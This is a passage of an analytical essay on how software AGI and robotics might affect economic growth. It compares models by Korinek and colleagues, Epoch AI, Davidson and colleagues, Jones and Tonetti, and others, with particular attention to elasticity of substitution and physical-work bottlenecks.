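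Added capital then more than doubles the gain. When AI takes over a task, the firm pays for computers instead of a worker, so it needs more capital. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all tasks and completes 90 percent of that work without a person, which moves 27 percent of labour's tasks to machines. The extra demand for capital raises its annual return after depreciation from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Higher returns attract investment, and the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI.

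In a rough calculation, higher TFP multiplies output by 1.13, the extra capital multiplies it by about 1.24, and higher unemployment reduces it by between 4 and 5 percent. Together, these effects raise output by about 34 percent, close to the 32.4 percent in the full model.

Capital's contribution to GDP depends on how readily investors supply it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. If it grew by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above the path without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, GDP would be 43 percent above that path. The average wage is even more sensitive, ranging from 9 percent below the path without AI to 30 percent above it.

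The assumption of 3 percent looks generous. Capital in the model starts at 3.5 years of GDP, so a 56 percent larger stock means extra equipment and buildings worth nearly two years of GDP. The economy would have to add them in about three and a half years, investing more than half of a normal year's GDP every year on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than past saving rates would supply. They justify this by noting that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that it can be built in a year or two.

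Even if the money is available, people have to build the chip factories, power stations and data centres. The extra capital would be worth more than a year of GDP even with the weaker response from investors. The 13 percent TFP gain is the more believable part of the extreme scenario because it follows from the assumptions about AI without requiring a construction boom of that size.

Most workers gain little from the extra output in the extreme scenario. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent while GDP grows by a third, so total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive the whole increase. Pay also shifts from office work to jobs that AI cannot do. A building firm that pays very little for drawings and accounts can take on more projects, but it needs more bricklayers, so their wages rise. The 34 percent rise in pay outside cognitive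 occupations depends on robots not doing those jobs.

The scenarios leave out advances in robotics and stop at 2030, and the growth rate of 15.4 percent should not be extended past that date. It reflects a one-time shift of office work to machines, and the shift slows as less of that work remains. Setting the cost of all cognitive work to zero in their TFP equation shows where it would end, if faster research is left aside:

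1 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.624)² ≈ 2.6

TFP would be about 2.6 times its level without AI, however good the software became. This figure depends on an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes the remaining manual work a bottleneck. A rise of that size would still transform the economy, but growth would then fall back unless robots or faster research sustained it.

### Automating all remote work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates what would happen if software could do all remote work. It defines remote work as anything a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, which makes this very nearly a forecast for software AGI. The estimate uses a standard formula for combining two kinds of work:

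Output = [0.34 × R^ρ + 0.66 × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R and N are the amounts of remote work and all other work, both relative to today's level. The weight of 0.34 is the share of job tasks that Epoch AI counts as remote. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. Epoch AI supposes that data centres come to host tens of billions of digital workers, which raises R by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It also supposes that half of the people whose remote work AI takes over move to in-person work, which raises N by about 26 percent.

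In the pessimistic case σ is 0.5, the same value that Korinek and colleagues use. The exponent is then −1, and a hundredfold increase in remote work gives:

Output = 1 / (0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26) ≈ 1.9

GDP nearly doubles. Adding ten times as many digital workers would barely raise it further, because by then in-person work is almost the only limit on output. A large part of the gain comes from people moving to in-person jobs. If none did, output would rise by only about 50 percent.

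In the optimistic case σ is 10, so plentiful remote work can make up for nearly all shortages of in-person work. Output then rises more than tenfold, and Epoch AI considers this case more likely. Neither case comes with a date. Over ten years, a doubling of GDP would mean growth of about 7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise would mean more than 25 percent.

The main evidence for a high elasticity comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Epoch AI argues that output would have fallen much further if remote work could not replace in-person work. Fitting the formula to US data gives an elasticity of 12.9, although Epoch AI warns that the number is not robust.

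The pandemic is weak evidence on whether more work that can be done remotely can make up for less physical work. Employers sent home the people whose work was easiest to do there, while nurses and lorry drivers kept going to work. This shows that an accountant can do the same work at home as in an office, but not that more accounting can make up for less nursing. Government support also held up spending, and official figures may have missed a fall in quality, such as when doctors replaced examinations with video calls.

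Epoch AI also compares remote work with skilled labour. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers mostly lies between 1 and 3, though it may be nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. But skill is only a rough proxy for whether work is remote, since many skilled workers, such as surgeons, need to be present, and many call centre staff without degrees do not.

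The pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from studies of how people trade off food against other goods. Epoch AI treats it as a lower bound, since people cannot live without food. Korinek and colleagues, however, use 0.5 as their central value and note that one recent study of automation assumes a lower one. At an elasticity of 0.2, automating all remote work would raise GDP by only about 40 percent, even if half of the displaced workers moved to in-person jobs.

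Epoch AI has a better reply to doubts about the pandemic evidence. Output may have held up because far more than 34 percent of work can be done remotely, so software could take over more of the economy. Under the formula, if 60 percent of work were remote and σ were 0.5, automating it would raise GDP more than fourfold. But Epoch AI's own count of tasks, which gives 34 percent, weakens this reply.

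The formula also omits the cost of chips and electricity, so the digital workers are effectively free, which tends to overstate the gains. Leaving out robots and any new technology the digital workers might invent tends to understate the gains. A doubling of GDP is a reasonable estimate of what software AGI could eventually do if in-person work remains a bottleneck. The tenfold figure requires an elasticity for which there is little direct evidence.

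### Two models that combine software with physical work

Epoch AI has also built a larger model, GATE, which people often cite in debates about software and explosive growth. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), ranks all the economy's labour tasks from easiest to hardest for AI. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do harder tasks, until it can do all of them.

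GATE pools physical and cognitive tasks, a simplification its developers acknowledge. In the model, fixing a leaking pipe differs from writing an email only in needing more compute, and no one has to build a robot to do it. Full automation in GATE therefore includes both software AGI and physical AGI.

In the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent, the paper's threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These results account for bottlenecks, since the default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. Growth is fast because investment can increase the number of digital workers much faster than a human population grows.

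Software alone could produce the first part of this acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that about 34 percent of tasks can be done remotely, so AI could automate 30 percent of tasks without doing any physical work. Reaching 50 percent would require robots. GATE therefore supports the view that software alone could raise growth sharply, but the forecasts for later stages depend on robots, which the model does not represent.

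Potlogea and Ho also tried to slow growth in the model. They let AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, made investors unsure how much work AI could ever do, and stopped workers from changing tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. That rate matches the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

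The model does much worse on investment. GATE calculates the spending that would be best for consumers in the long run, which for 2025 is $25 trillion of investment in AI. The largest commitments at the time, such as OpenAI's Stargate project, were around $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but they accept that investors may see obstacles missing from the model. They also consider its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Investment creates the digital workers that drive growth in GATE, so an error in investment also affects the growth rates. Leaving out slow adoption also raises the forecasts, because AI in GATE can start work on a task without waiting for firms to reorganise.

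*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from RAND, models a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers entirely. AI tools add about 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Across many simulations of 2025 to 2045, the Agent World economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the Tool World economy on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median simulation.

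By 2045 the economy with agents is about 3.6 times as large as the one without them. A steady growth lead of 3.8 percentage points a year would make it about 2.1 times as large after twenty years, so a few simulations with extreme growth probably pull the average up. Sytsma describes the agents mostly in terms of cognitive ability, but they also enter production as "robot labor" that can replace people in making goods. The result therefore measures the value of removing the limit that human population growth places on the workforce, and it can't be used to determine how much software would add without robots.

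### AI that does research

Faster research is the main reason to expect software to have a lasting effect on growth. Korinek and colleagues include it in their scenarios but find that it hardly matters by 2030. They assume the country spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI, so the research budget in the extreme scenario grows by about a third along with GDP. If the budget stayed that much larger, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger than it would be without AI, but this would take decades. By 2030 it is only 0.6 percent larger.

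The effect stays small because physical tasks limit research as much as they limit production, and because ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that a second doubling of economy-wide TFP takes more than eight times as much research as the first.

Their model also has no link from research to better AI. They assume a saving on each task and write that this number already includes any gains from AI improving itself. So self-improving AI could be one reason the saving reaches 55 percent in the extreme scenario, even though the results for research would not show it.

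*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different result, although Korinek co-authored both papers. Its model divides research into sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design faster chips, which would let AI run more experiments on software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these effects together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

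In a simplified case with one sector, suppose AI does all the research on its own software, and each doubling of the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do with the same chips, but each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.6 / 2, or 9.6 months, and the third takes about 7.7. The times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of doublings would fit into five years. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. If it took 2.5 times as much, the second doubling would take 15 months and the third nearly 19.

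The economy-wide factor of more than eight is far above that threshold. A forecast of explosive growth therefore depends on ideas being much easier to find in software than in general, or on strong help from links between sectors and a growing research budget. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, growth reached a singularity within six years. Mathematically, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. In practice, growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy or materials, stopped it.

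The two papers are compatible. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this kind of acceleration. Even if full automation of software research had begun in late 2026, a six-year run would end around 2032, after their scenarios stop. The forecasts differ mainly because Davidson and colleagues start from AI that does all software research, which the Anthropic scenarios never assume. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues helps show what would follow if AI did all software research, but it provides no evidence that AI will soon do so.

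Some version of the feedback loop already exists. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI companies report that AI is speeding up their own research. The paper distinguishes improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI produces with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already do, and increasing it is like adding more automated researchers. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.

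The loop could stop if people still had to choose which experiments to run, because a million more automated programmers would soon be waiting for their decisions. For the loop to continue, AI therefore has to keep becoming more capable as well as more efficient. In a related result, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

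Compute could also run short, since AI researchers need chips for their experiments. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers three feedback loops separately. It gives about a 50 percent chance that better software would by itself be enough to keep AI progress accelerating, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology and about 80 percent for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements that draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who also co-wrote the Davidson paper. Producing more chips has the highest estimate but also depends most on physical work, because people or machines have to build and run the factories.

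Faster AI progress would not necessarily speed up economic growth. Potlogea and Ho point out that in popular accounts of a "software intelligence explosion", AI improves rapidly while economic growth changes little. Even if a program became a thousand times more efficient at designing drugs, those drugs would still have to go through clinical trials.

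## Why physical work may limit what software can add

Many economists doubt that software alone could transform growth, because most of what people buy also takes physical work. Their argument has three premises. First, output needs both cognitive and physical tasks. A house, for example, takes drawings and permits as well as concrete and wiring. Second, the two kinds of work substitute poorly for each other, since extra drawings cannot make up for a missing roof. Third, software AGI would make only cognitive work abundant. If all three premises hold, additional cognitive work becomes less valuable as it grows more plentiful. Buyers spend more of their money on the physical work that is still scarce, and total output approaches a ceiling that better software cannot raise.

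By definition, software AGI can do cognitive work but not physical work, and few people dispute that the economy needs both. Most of the disagreement is about how well one can substitute for the other. Epoch AI's estimates of the effect of automating all remote work range from a doubling of GDP to more than a tenfold rise, mostly because of different assumptions about this substitution.

### How high the ceiling is

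The height of the ceiling follows from the formula that Epoch AI used for remote work, which economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

Output = [s × C^ρ + (1 − s) × P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C and P are the amounts of cognitive and physical work, each relative to today's level. The weight s is the cognitive share of today's spending. The elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same however scarce either kind of work becomes.

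Now let software supply unlimited cognitive work while physical work stays at 1. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks towards zero as C grows. (At an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, ρ is −1 and C^ρ is simply 1/C.) The cognitive term drops out of the bracket and leaves:

Maximum output = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

If s is 0.624, the share of US employees in occupations that Korinek and colleagues classify as cognitive, then 1/(1 − s) is 2.66. The maximum increase in output is 2.66 raised to an exponent that depends on the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output can rise at most 2.66-fold. At 0.2 the exponent is 0.25 and the maximum is 1.28-fold, while at 0.8 the exponent is 4 and the maximum is about 50-fold. If the elasticity is one or more, there is no maximum.

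Most of the gain comes early. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Cognitive work, relative to today | Output, relative to today | Share of spending that goes to cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 45% |
| 10 | 2.28 | 14% |
| 100 | 2.62 | 2% |
| Unlimited | 2.66 | 0% |

The last column shows why the gains run out. Once software has multiplied cognitive work by a hundred, people spend about 2 percent of their money on it, so another doubling adds less than 1 percent to output. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling cognitive work is enough to bring output within about three percentage points of its ceiling. At 0.8, the ceiling is too high to matter much. A thousandfold increase in cognitive work would raise output 18-fold, and computing power would probably run short long before output neared its 50-fold ceiling.

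Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios. If cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and AI replaces all of it, GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives the same answer with s at 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.2, so the small gain comes from a very pessimistic assumption about how well inputs substitute for one another.

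The 0.624 figure is also open to question because it is a share of employment, not output. Replacing it with 0.46, the share of US wages that goes to jobs people could do from home, lowers the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 from 2.66 to 1.85.

### When desk workers take up physical work

The calculation so far keeps physical output fixed, which is too strict. If software did all the cognitive work, 62.4 percent of workers would be free to do something else, and some would learn to lay bricks or care for the elderly. Once cognitive work is unlimited, total output rises in proportion to physical work. If every displaced worker moved to physical work, the physical workforce and the ceiling on output would both be 2.66 times as large. If half of them moved, both would be 1.83 times as large.

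| Elasticity of substitution | Nobody moves, cognitive share 46% | Nobody moves, share 62.4% | Half move, share 62.4% | All move, share 62.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 2.66 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 50 | 92 | 133 |

When cognitive and physical work are poor substitutes, software AGI would raise output mainly by freeing cognitive workers, such as accountants, to do physical work. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, unlimited cognitive work alone adds 28 percent to output. Moving all cognitive workers into physical work then raises output to 3.4 times today's level.

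The two right-hand columns rest on the optimistic assumptions that a former accountant lays bricks as well as a bricklayer does and that someone supplies the extra tools, vehicles and building sites. Korinek and colleagues expect workers to move slowly. In their model, an unemployed cognitive worker searches for jobs outside the cognitive group only 17 percent as effectively as for jobs within it, a figure they based on how often job-finders changed groups in the 2010s. In their extreme scenario they lower it to 4 percent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. The ceiling with half of workers moving is therefore a better guide to the economy a decade or two after software AGI than to the first few years.

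### From Baumol to weak links

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that when productivity grows fast in some industries and slowly in others, the slow industries become relatively more expensive, because they have to match the rising wages their workers could earn elsewhere. If people still want what the slow industries make, those industries take up a growing share of spending and slow the growth of the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates it with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI that makes writing a hundred times faster but leaves construction unchanged might only double the size of this economy. The article also cites research by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson finding that uneven innovation across industries has slowed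 US productivity growth.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies Baumol's idea to AI. In its model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Automating more tasks raises machines' share of income, but it also makes those tasks cheaper, so people spend less on them, which pushes the share back down. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The economy grows at a steady, ordinary rate, and people still earn about two thirds of all income even when almost all tasks are automated, because the few tasks they keep are essential and expensive.

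Output in that simulation has no ceiling, however, because automation keeps spreading to the remaining tasks. Output has a ceiling only if automation stops at a fixed boundary, such as the line between screen work and manual work. The argument that physical work limits what software can add therefore depends on how long that boundary stays fixed. If robots took over even a few percent of physical tasks each year, the ceiling would rise each year too.

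Aghion and colleagues call tasks that hold back output in this way weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although millions of other parts worked. Some weak links are cognitive rather than physical. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. Software AGI would by definition remove that weak link. When comparing software with robots, the weak links that matter are those that even a perfect remote worker could not remove.

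Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, made the most detailed attempt to quantify weak links. They studied US productivity growth since 1950 and found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth came from automating more tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while the machines improved just as they did, 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving machines that do the same tasks soon adds little, because the tasks people still do limit output.

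That 87 percent relies on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". No official statistics show which tasks firms automated each year, so they used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate this. They also assume that firms automate tasks with high labour costs first.

Two simulations project growth under different rates of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, yearly growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI instead automates the whole economy at the much faster pace seen in the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back total output.

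These results are preliminary and have already changed. In an earlier version, Jones and Tonetti reported that faster automation would raise output by 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak about the paper in 2026, describes a fast scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 with an elasticity of 0.2. Growth can therefore reach double digits even when weak links severely limit output, if automation spreads quickly to all kinds of tasks.

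### The evidence for a low elasticity

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, software could raise output to at most about 1.5 times today's level if no workers moved. They infer the value from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. When wages rise, a firm can buy more of the tasks that machines already do or give machines new tasks. The studies measure both responses together, but the elasticity between tasks should reflect only the first, so it should be lower than the measured number. The estimates they cite are about 0.3 in a review of many studies, 0.4 to 0.5 in a second source and 0.5 to 0.7 in a third.

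All of these estimates are below one, which is decent evidence that tasks in general are poor substitutes. But they measure substitution between labour and capital, which both do cognitive as well as physical work, so they don't directly show how easily cognitive work can replace physical work. A firm that cannot easily replace workers with machines might still find it easy to replace site visits with better planning.

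The value of 0.5 in the Anthropic scenarios comes from a more relevant comparison. Korinek and colleagues trace it to a study by Anders Humlum that estimated substitution between three broad groups of occupations. They add that estimates range from below one to above one, and that some of the higher ones also come from occupational data.

Jones and Tonetti's second kind of evidence comes from computers. The share of US business income that pays for computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share would have risen as it got cheaper, because firms would have bought enough extra computing to outweigh the fall in price. According to Conversable Economist, Jones also points out that a desktop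 computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

But the computer share fell too little to establish an elasticity of 0.3. If computing had become a thousand times cheaper over those years and firms had used it for exactly the same tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut its share of income from 4.3 percent to about 0.03 percent. A drop to only 3.0 percent would instead imply an elasticity of about 0.95, which leaves almost no ceiling. Firms did find new uses for computers, which in Jones and Tonetti's account kept the share up. But the same data fit either a low elasticity with many new uses or a high elasticity with few.

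Jones is an author of four of the works in this debate, including the Anthropic scenarios, so their agreement that tasks are poor substitutes is weaker evidence than it seems. The evidence best supports an elasticity of substitution somewhat below one, but whether it is 0.3 or 0.8 is unsettled. The ceiling is 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50 at 0.8.

### A model with an 80-year gap

Robots may also arrive much later than software because physical tasks take more computing. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that many tasks that are easy for people, such as walking or picking up a cup, are hard for machines, and that the reverse is often true of tasks such as chess. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, added this observation to Restrepo's model of growth under AGI, in which machines eventually take over all essential work. Bara divided the work into a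 cognitive task and a physical task, each with a different computing requirement.

In Bara's numerical example, matching an hour of human work takes 10^14 computer operations for the cognitive task and 10^21 for the physical one, ten million times as many. People supply a billion hours of work a year, so replacing all of those hours would take 10^23 operations a year in cognitive work and 10^30 in physical work. The world's computing power starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by about 22 percent annually. It reaches the cognitive threshold after growing tenfold, which takes 11.5 years, and the physical threshold after growing a hundred-million-fold, which takes 92.1 years.

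The gap of about 80 years depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. In the 2026 draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham treats a yearly doubling of the number of AI workers that the world's chips could run as a conservative extrapolation. If computing power doubled every year, the gap in Bara's model would be about 23 years, with cognitive work automated after 3.3 years and physical work after 26.6.

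The ratio of ten million matters as much, and Bara chose the highest value that the estimates in the paper's introduction allow. Those estimates put reasoning tasks at 10^11 to 10^13 operations and robot control at 10^15 to 10^18, so the ratio could be as low as a hundred. At that ratio, the gap would be 23 years with Bara's growth rate and under 7 years with yearly doubling. Bara also assumes a workforce of only about 500,000 full-time workers. A realistic number would delay both dates equally and leave the gap unchanged.

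More basically, the dates rest on computing figures whose units seem inconsistent. The introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 as 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but the example uses the same number per year, a rate about 32 million times lower. If the example used the per-second figure and nothing else changed, the world would already have passed the cognitive threshold in 2025 and would reach the physical one about six years later. The model is useful for showing what determines the gap, but neither 11.5 nor 92 years is a reliable forecast.

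Physical work does not limit output very much in this model. Bara's example uses an elasticity of exactly one, so output has no ceiling. Once software does the cognitive half, output grows about half as fast as computing power, or roughly 10 percent a year on Bara's assumptions and 41 percent if computing doubles yearly. The slow progress of robots instead protects workers' share of income, which stays at one half as long as people do the physical task. Bara presents this as the main result, in contrast to Restrepo's conclusion that workers' share falls towards zero.

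### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, and they show that an undergraduate textbook model produces it when machines replace labour fast enough. But they list five assumptions that they say must all hold for growth to exceed 10 percent a year, and they doubt that the assumptions will hold in the next 10 to 15 years. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

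They advise starting from the level of output. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6 percent. By the same calculation, the 2.66-fold ceiling above comes to 6.7 percent a year over 15 years, or nearly 9 percent with ordinary growth of 2 percent added. If all displaced workers moved into physical work, the 7.1-fold gain would be enough for double-digit growth. The ceiling does not limit how quickly the gains arrive, however. If the 2.66-fold gain arrived within five years, growth would average over 20 percent a year and then fall back.

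The first assumption on their list, fast automation across the whole economy, is about this question of speed. A brief boom can happen under a weaker assumption. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in one year even though AI does only 30 percent of all tasks.

Forecasts of double-digit growth also assume that people will keep spending heavily on what machines make. Baumol's cost disease is a reason to doubt this, and Moll and Imas name several things that could draw spending away: messy jobs that are hard to automate fully, scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods", which are services people value because a person provides them. Their argument therefore extends beyond manual work. Live-in care, for example, could still limit growth even if capable robots were widespread, if patients insisted on a human carer.

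Cunningham replies that people have spent two centuries doing the opposite, giving up the local tailor for factory clothes and the local musician for recordings. He adds that even if people kept paying for human teachers and therapists, machines could still double the output of everything else each year. Those quantities could double, but GDP weights each good by what people spend on it. If machine-made goods fell to 5 percent of spending, doubling their output would add at most about 5 percent to GDP.

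Growth also needs buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. The Anthropic scenarios leave out most of this, since Korinek and colleagues do not model the fall in demand that could follow when many people lose their jobs. Such forecasts also assume that AI-driven cyberattacks will not destroy much economic value, which Moll and Imas warn may be wrong. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links make this risk worse, because an attacker who breaks one essential link, such as the financial system, can stop everything that depends on it.

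The last assumption on the list is that AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively. The extreme scenario shows that a single year of double-digit growth does not require this, but sustained double-digit growth probably does. So the claim that all five assumptions must hold is too strong for a short boom but close to right for a decade or more of growth above 10 percent, at least while robots remain scarce. The list is most useful for challenging forecasters who go directly from better AI to faster growth without saying what people would buy or who would make it.

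### Would the elasticity stay the same?

The ceiling on what software can add comes from applying a formula far outside the range of its data. Economists estimate elasticities from ordinary changes, such as a 10% wage increase, but the argument for the ceiling uses them to predict the effects of a hundredfold increase in cognitive work. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy warned that a growth model's simplifications become less trustworthy the further one moves from the setting it was built to explain. Clancy was arguing against explosive growth, but his warning applies equally to models that rule it out.

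The elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work could be higher for large price changes than for small ones. A builder who gets slightly cheaper drawings will build the same house. With unlimited design work, the builder could switch to a house that a factory makes in panels and a small crew bolts together in a day, replacing much of the physical work with cognitive work. A clinic could likewise replace many visits with remote monitoring. Changes like these take years and rarely show up in data on how firms respond to modest price changes.

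The elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work could also turn out lower. People may eventually have all the legal advice, films and bookkeeping they want, after which more cognitive work would be worth nothing to them. The ceiling on output is very sensitive to the elasticity chosen. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the ceiling nearly twentyfold, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by more than a hundred again.

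Potlogea and Ho report that in GATE, even bottlenecks much tighter than the default usually don't prevent a large acceleration in growth. This is weaker evidence against the ceiling than it appears, because AI in GATE eventually does every task, including physical ones, so no task stays scarce permanently. The result does show that a low elasticity cannot hold growth down for long if automation continues.

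Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a related objection to Jones and Tonetti, that inventors would direct their efforts at the bottleneck. As physical work became the most expensive part of production, a better brick-laying machine would become more valuable, and software AGI would supply plenty of engineers to design one. This is a strong point about the long run, but it does not remove the ceiling by itself, because someone still has to build and test the machine. It does give a reason to expect the boundary between software and physical work to move faster than it did in the past.

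### Goods that need less physical work

The formula also holds the mix of goods people buy constant. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that consumption "dematerializes" as people get richer. Most people would not want ten houses and would instead spend more on items with a high value for their weight, such as computer chips and medical devices, and on increasingly elaborate hospitals. The essay suggests that research, design and coordination, all of which software could provide, may limit the supply of such goods more than physical work does.

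In the formula, such a shift lowers the weight on physical work. If that weight fell from 0.376 to 0.2, the ceiling would rise from 2.66 to 5 at an elasticity of 0.5, but only from 1.28 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.2. New goods therefore raise the ceiling most where the two kinds of work already substitute fairly well for each other.

Jones and Tonetti largely leave out new goods. They assume a fixed set of tasks and treat an invention as a better way to do one of them, such as ploughing with a tractor instead of an ox. They also explored a version in which inventors create entirely new goods, and say that it gave many of the same predictions but was much more complicated. Their slow forecasts are therefore least reliable on the effects of new goods.

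But the essay's own example shows why the physical share might not fall by much. An elaborate hospital needs builders, cleaners, and nurses to wash and lift patients. Rich countries have already moved much of their spending from heavy goods to services, and Aghion and colleagues note that productivity has grown relatively slowly in many of those services, which is how the cost disease arises. For the physical share to fall by much, goods that need no physical work would have to take spending away from care, housing and food as well as from cars and furniture.

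These replies would be unnecessary if machines could also do the physical work. Cunningham, who counts physical tasks done through a robot as part of AGI, argues that anyone who still sees a human bottleneck is describing a world before AGI. Bayesian Investor likewise says that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects general-purpose robots around 2030. In this view, growth would then be limited by things like energy.

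## Forecasts in which machines do both kinds of work

If software made cognitive work unlimited, total output would rise in proportion to physical work. People do much of the physical work today, so its supply depends on the number of workers. Physical AGI would let robots do this work, so an economy could raise its maximum output each year by building more robots, some of which would help build the next ones. Labour would no longer limit output, and growth would depend on how fast machines can build more machines.

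*Explosive Growth from Substitution*, an essay on LessWrong, compares replacing labour with machines to the Industrial Revolution. Land had long limited production, and the essay argues that growth took off when new technology let other inputs replace it. Replacing labour could have a similar effect, though the essay concedes that current data are little help in judging how close this is.

Automated labour would also strengthen the feedback between output and research. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* points out that a larger economy could then build more labour as well as more capital and better ideas, so each round of investment would raise output by more than it raised inputs. Epoch AI considers this strong but not conclusive evidence that growth would accelerate, since other bottlenecks may also be holding growth down.

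### Hardware and software

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024), a Brookings Institution working paper, divides production into physical action and instructions. It calls whatever performs the action hardware and whatever supplies the instructions software. In this sense, a bricklayer's muscles are hardware and their knowledge is software.

Output = F(hardware, software)

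Hardware = physical labour + machines, including computers

Software = technical knowledge × (human cognitive work + programs running on computers)

Machines can replace human muscles and programs can replace human thought, but production requires both hardware and software. A construction project, for example, needs both a crane and instructions for what to build. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software to be less than one.

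Before industrialization, muscle power and land limited output. Industrial machines removed that limit, but people still had to supply the instructions, so cognitive work became scarce and well paid. Under full automation, firms can copy a program onto every computer they own. Software then grows with the stock of computers and with improvements in technical knowledge, so hardware becomes the scarce input.

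Output growth eventually follows hardware growth, as a small example shows. Suppose hardware and software have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The number of machines, including computers, doubles each period, and so does technical knowledge, so software quadruples. Output grows by a factor of 2.67 in the first period, then 2.40, 2.22 and 2.12, approaching the factor of two by which hardware grows. Physical work still limits output, but that limit doubles every period.

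US data fit the first part of this story. Growiec and colleagues estimate that between 1968 and 2019 digital software grew by 4.8 percent a year, human cognitive work and physical capital by 2.8 percent each, and physical labour by 0.8 percent. Their measurements are crude. For example, they decided how much of each type of equipment counts as software by looking at how manual its users' jobs are.

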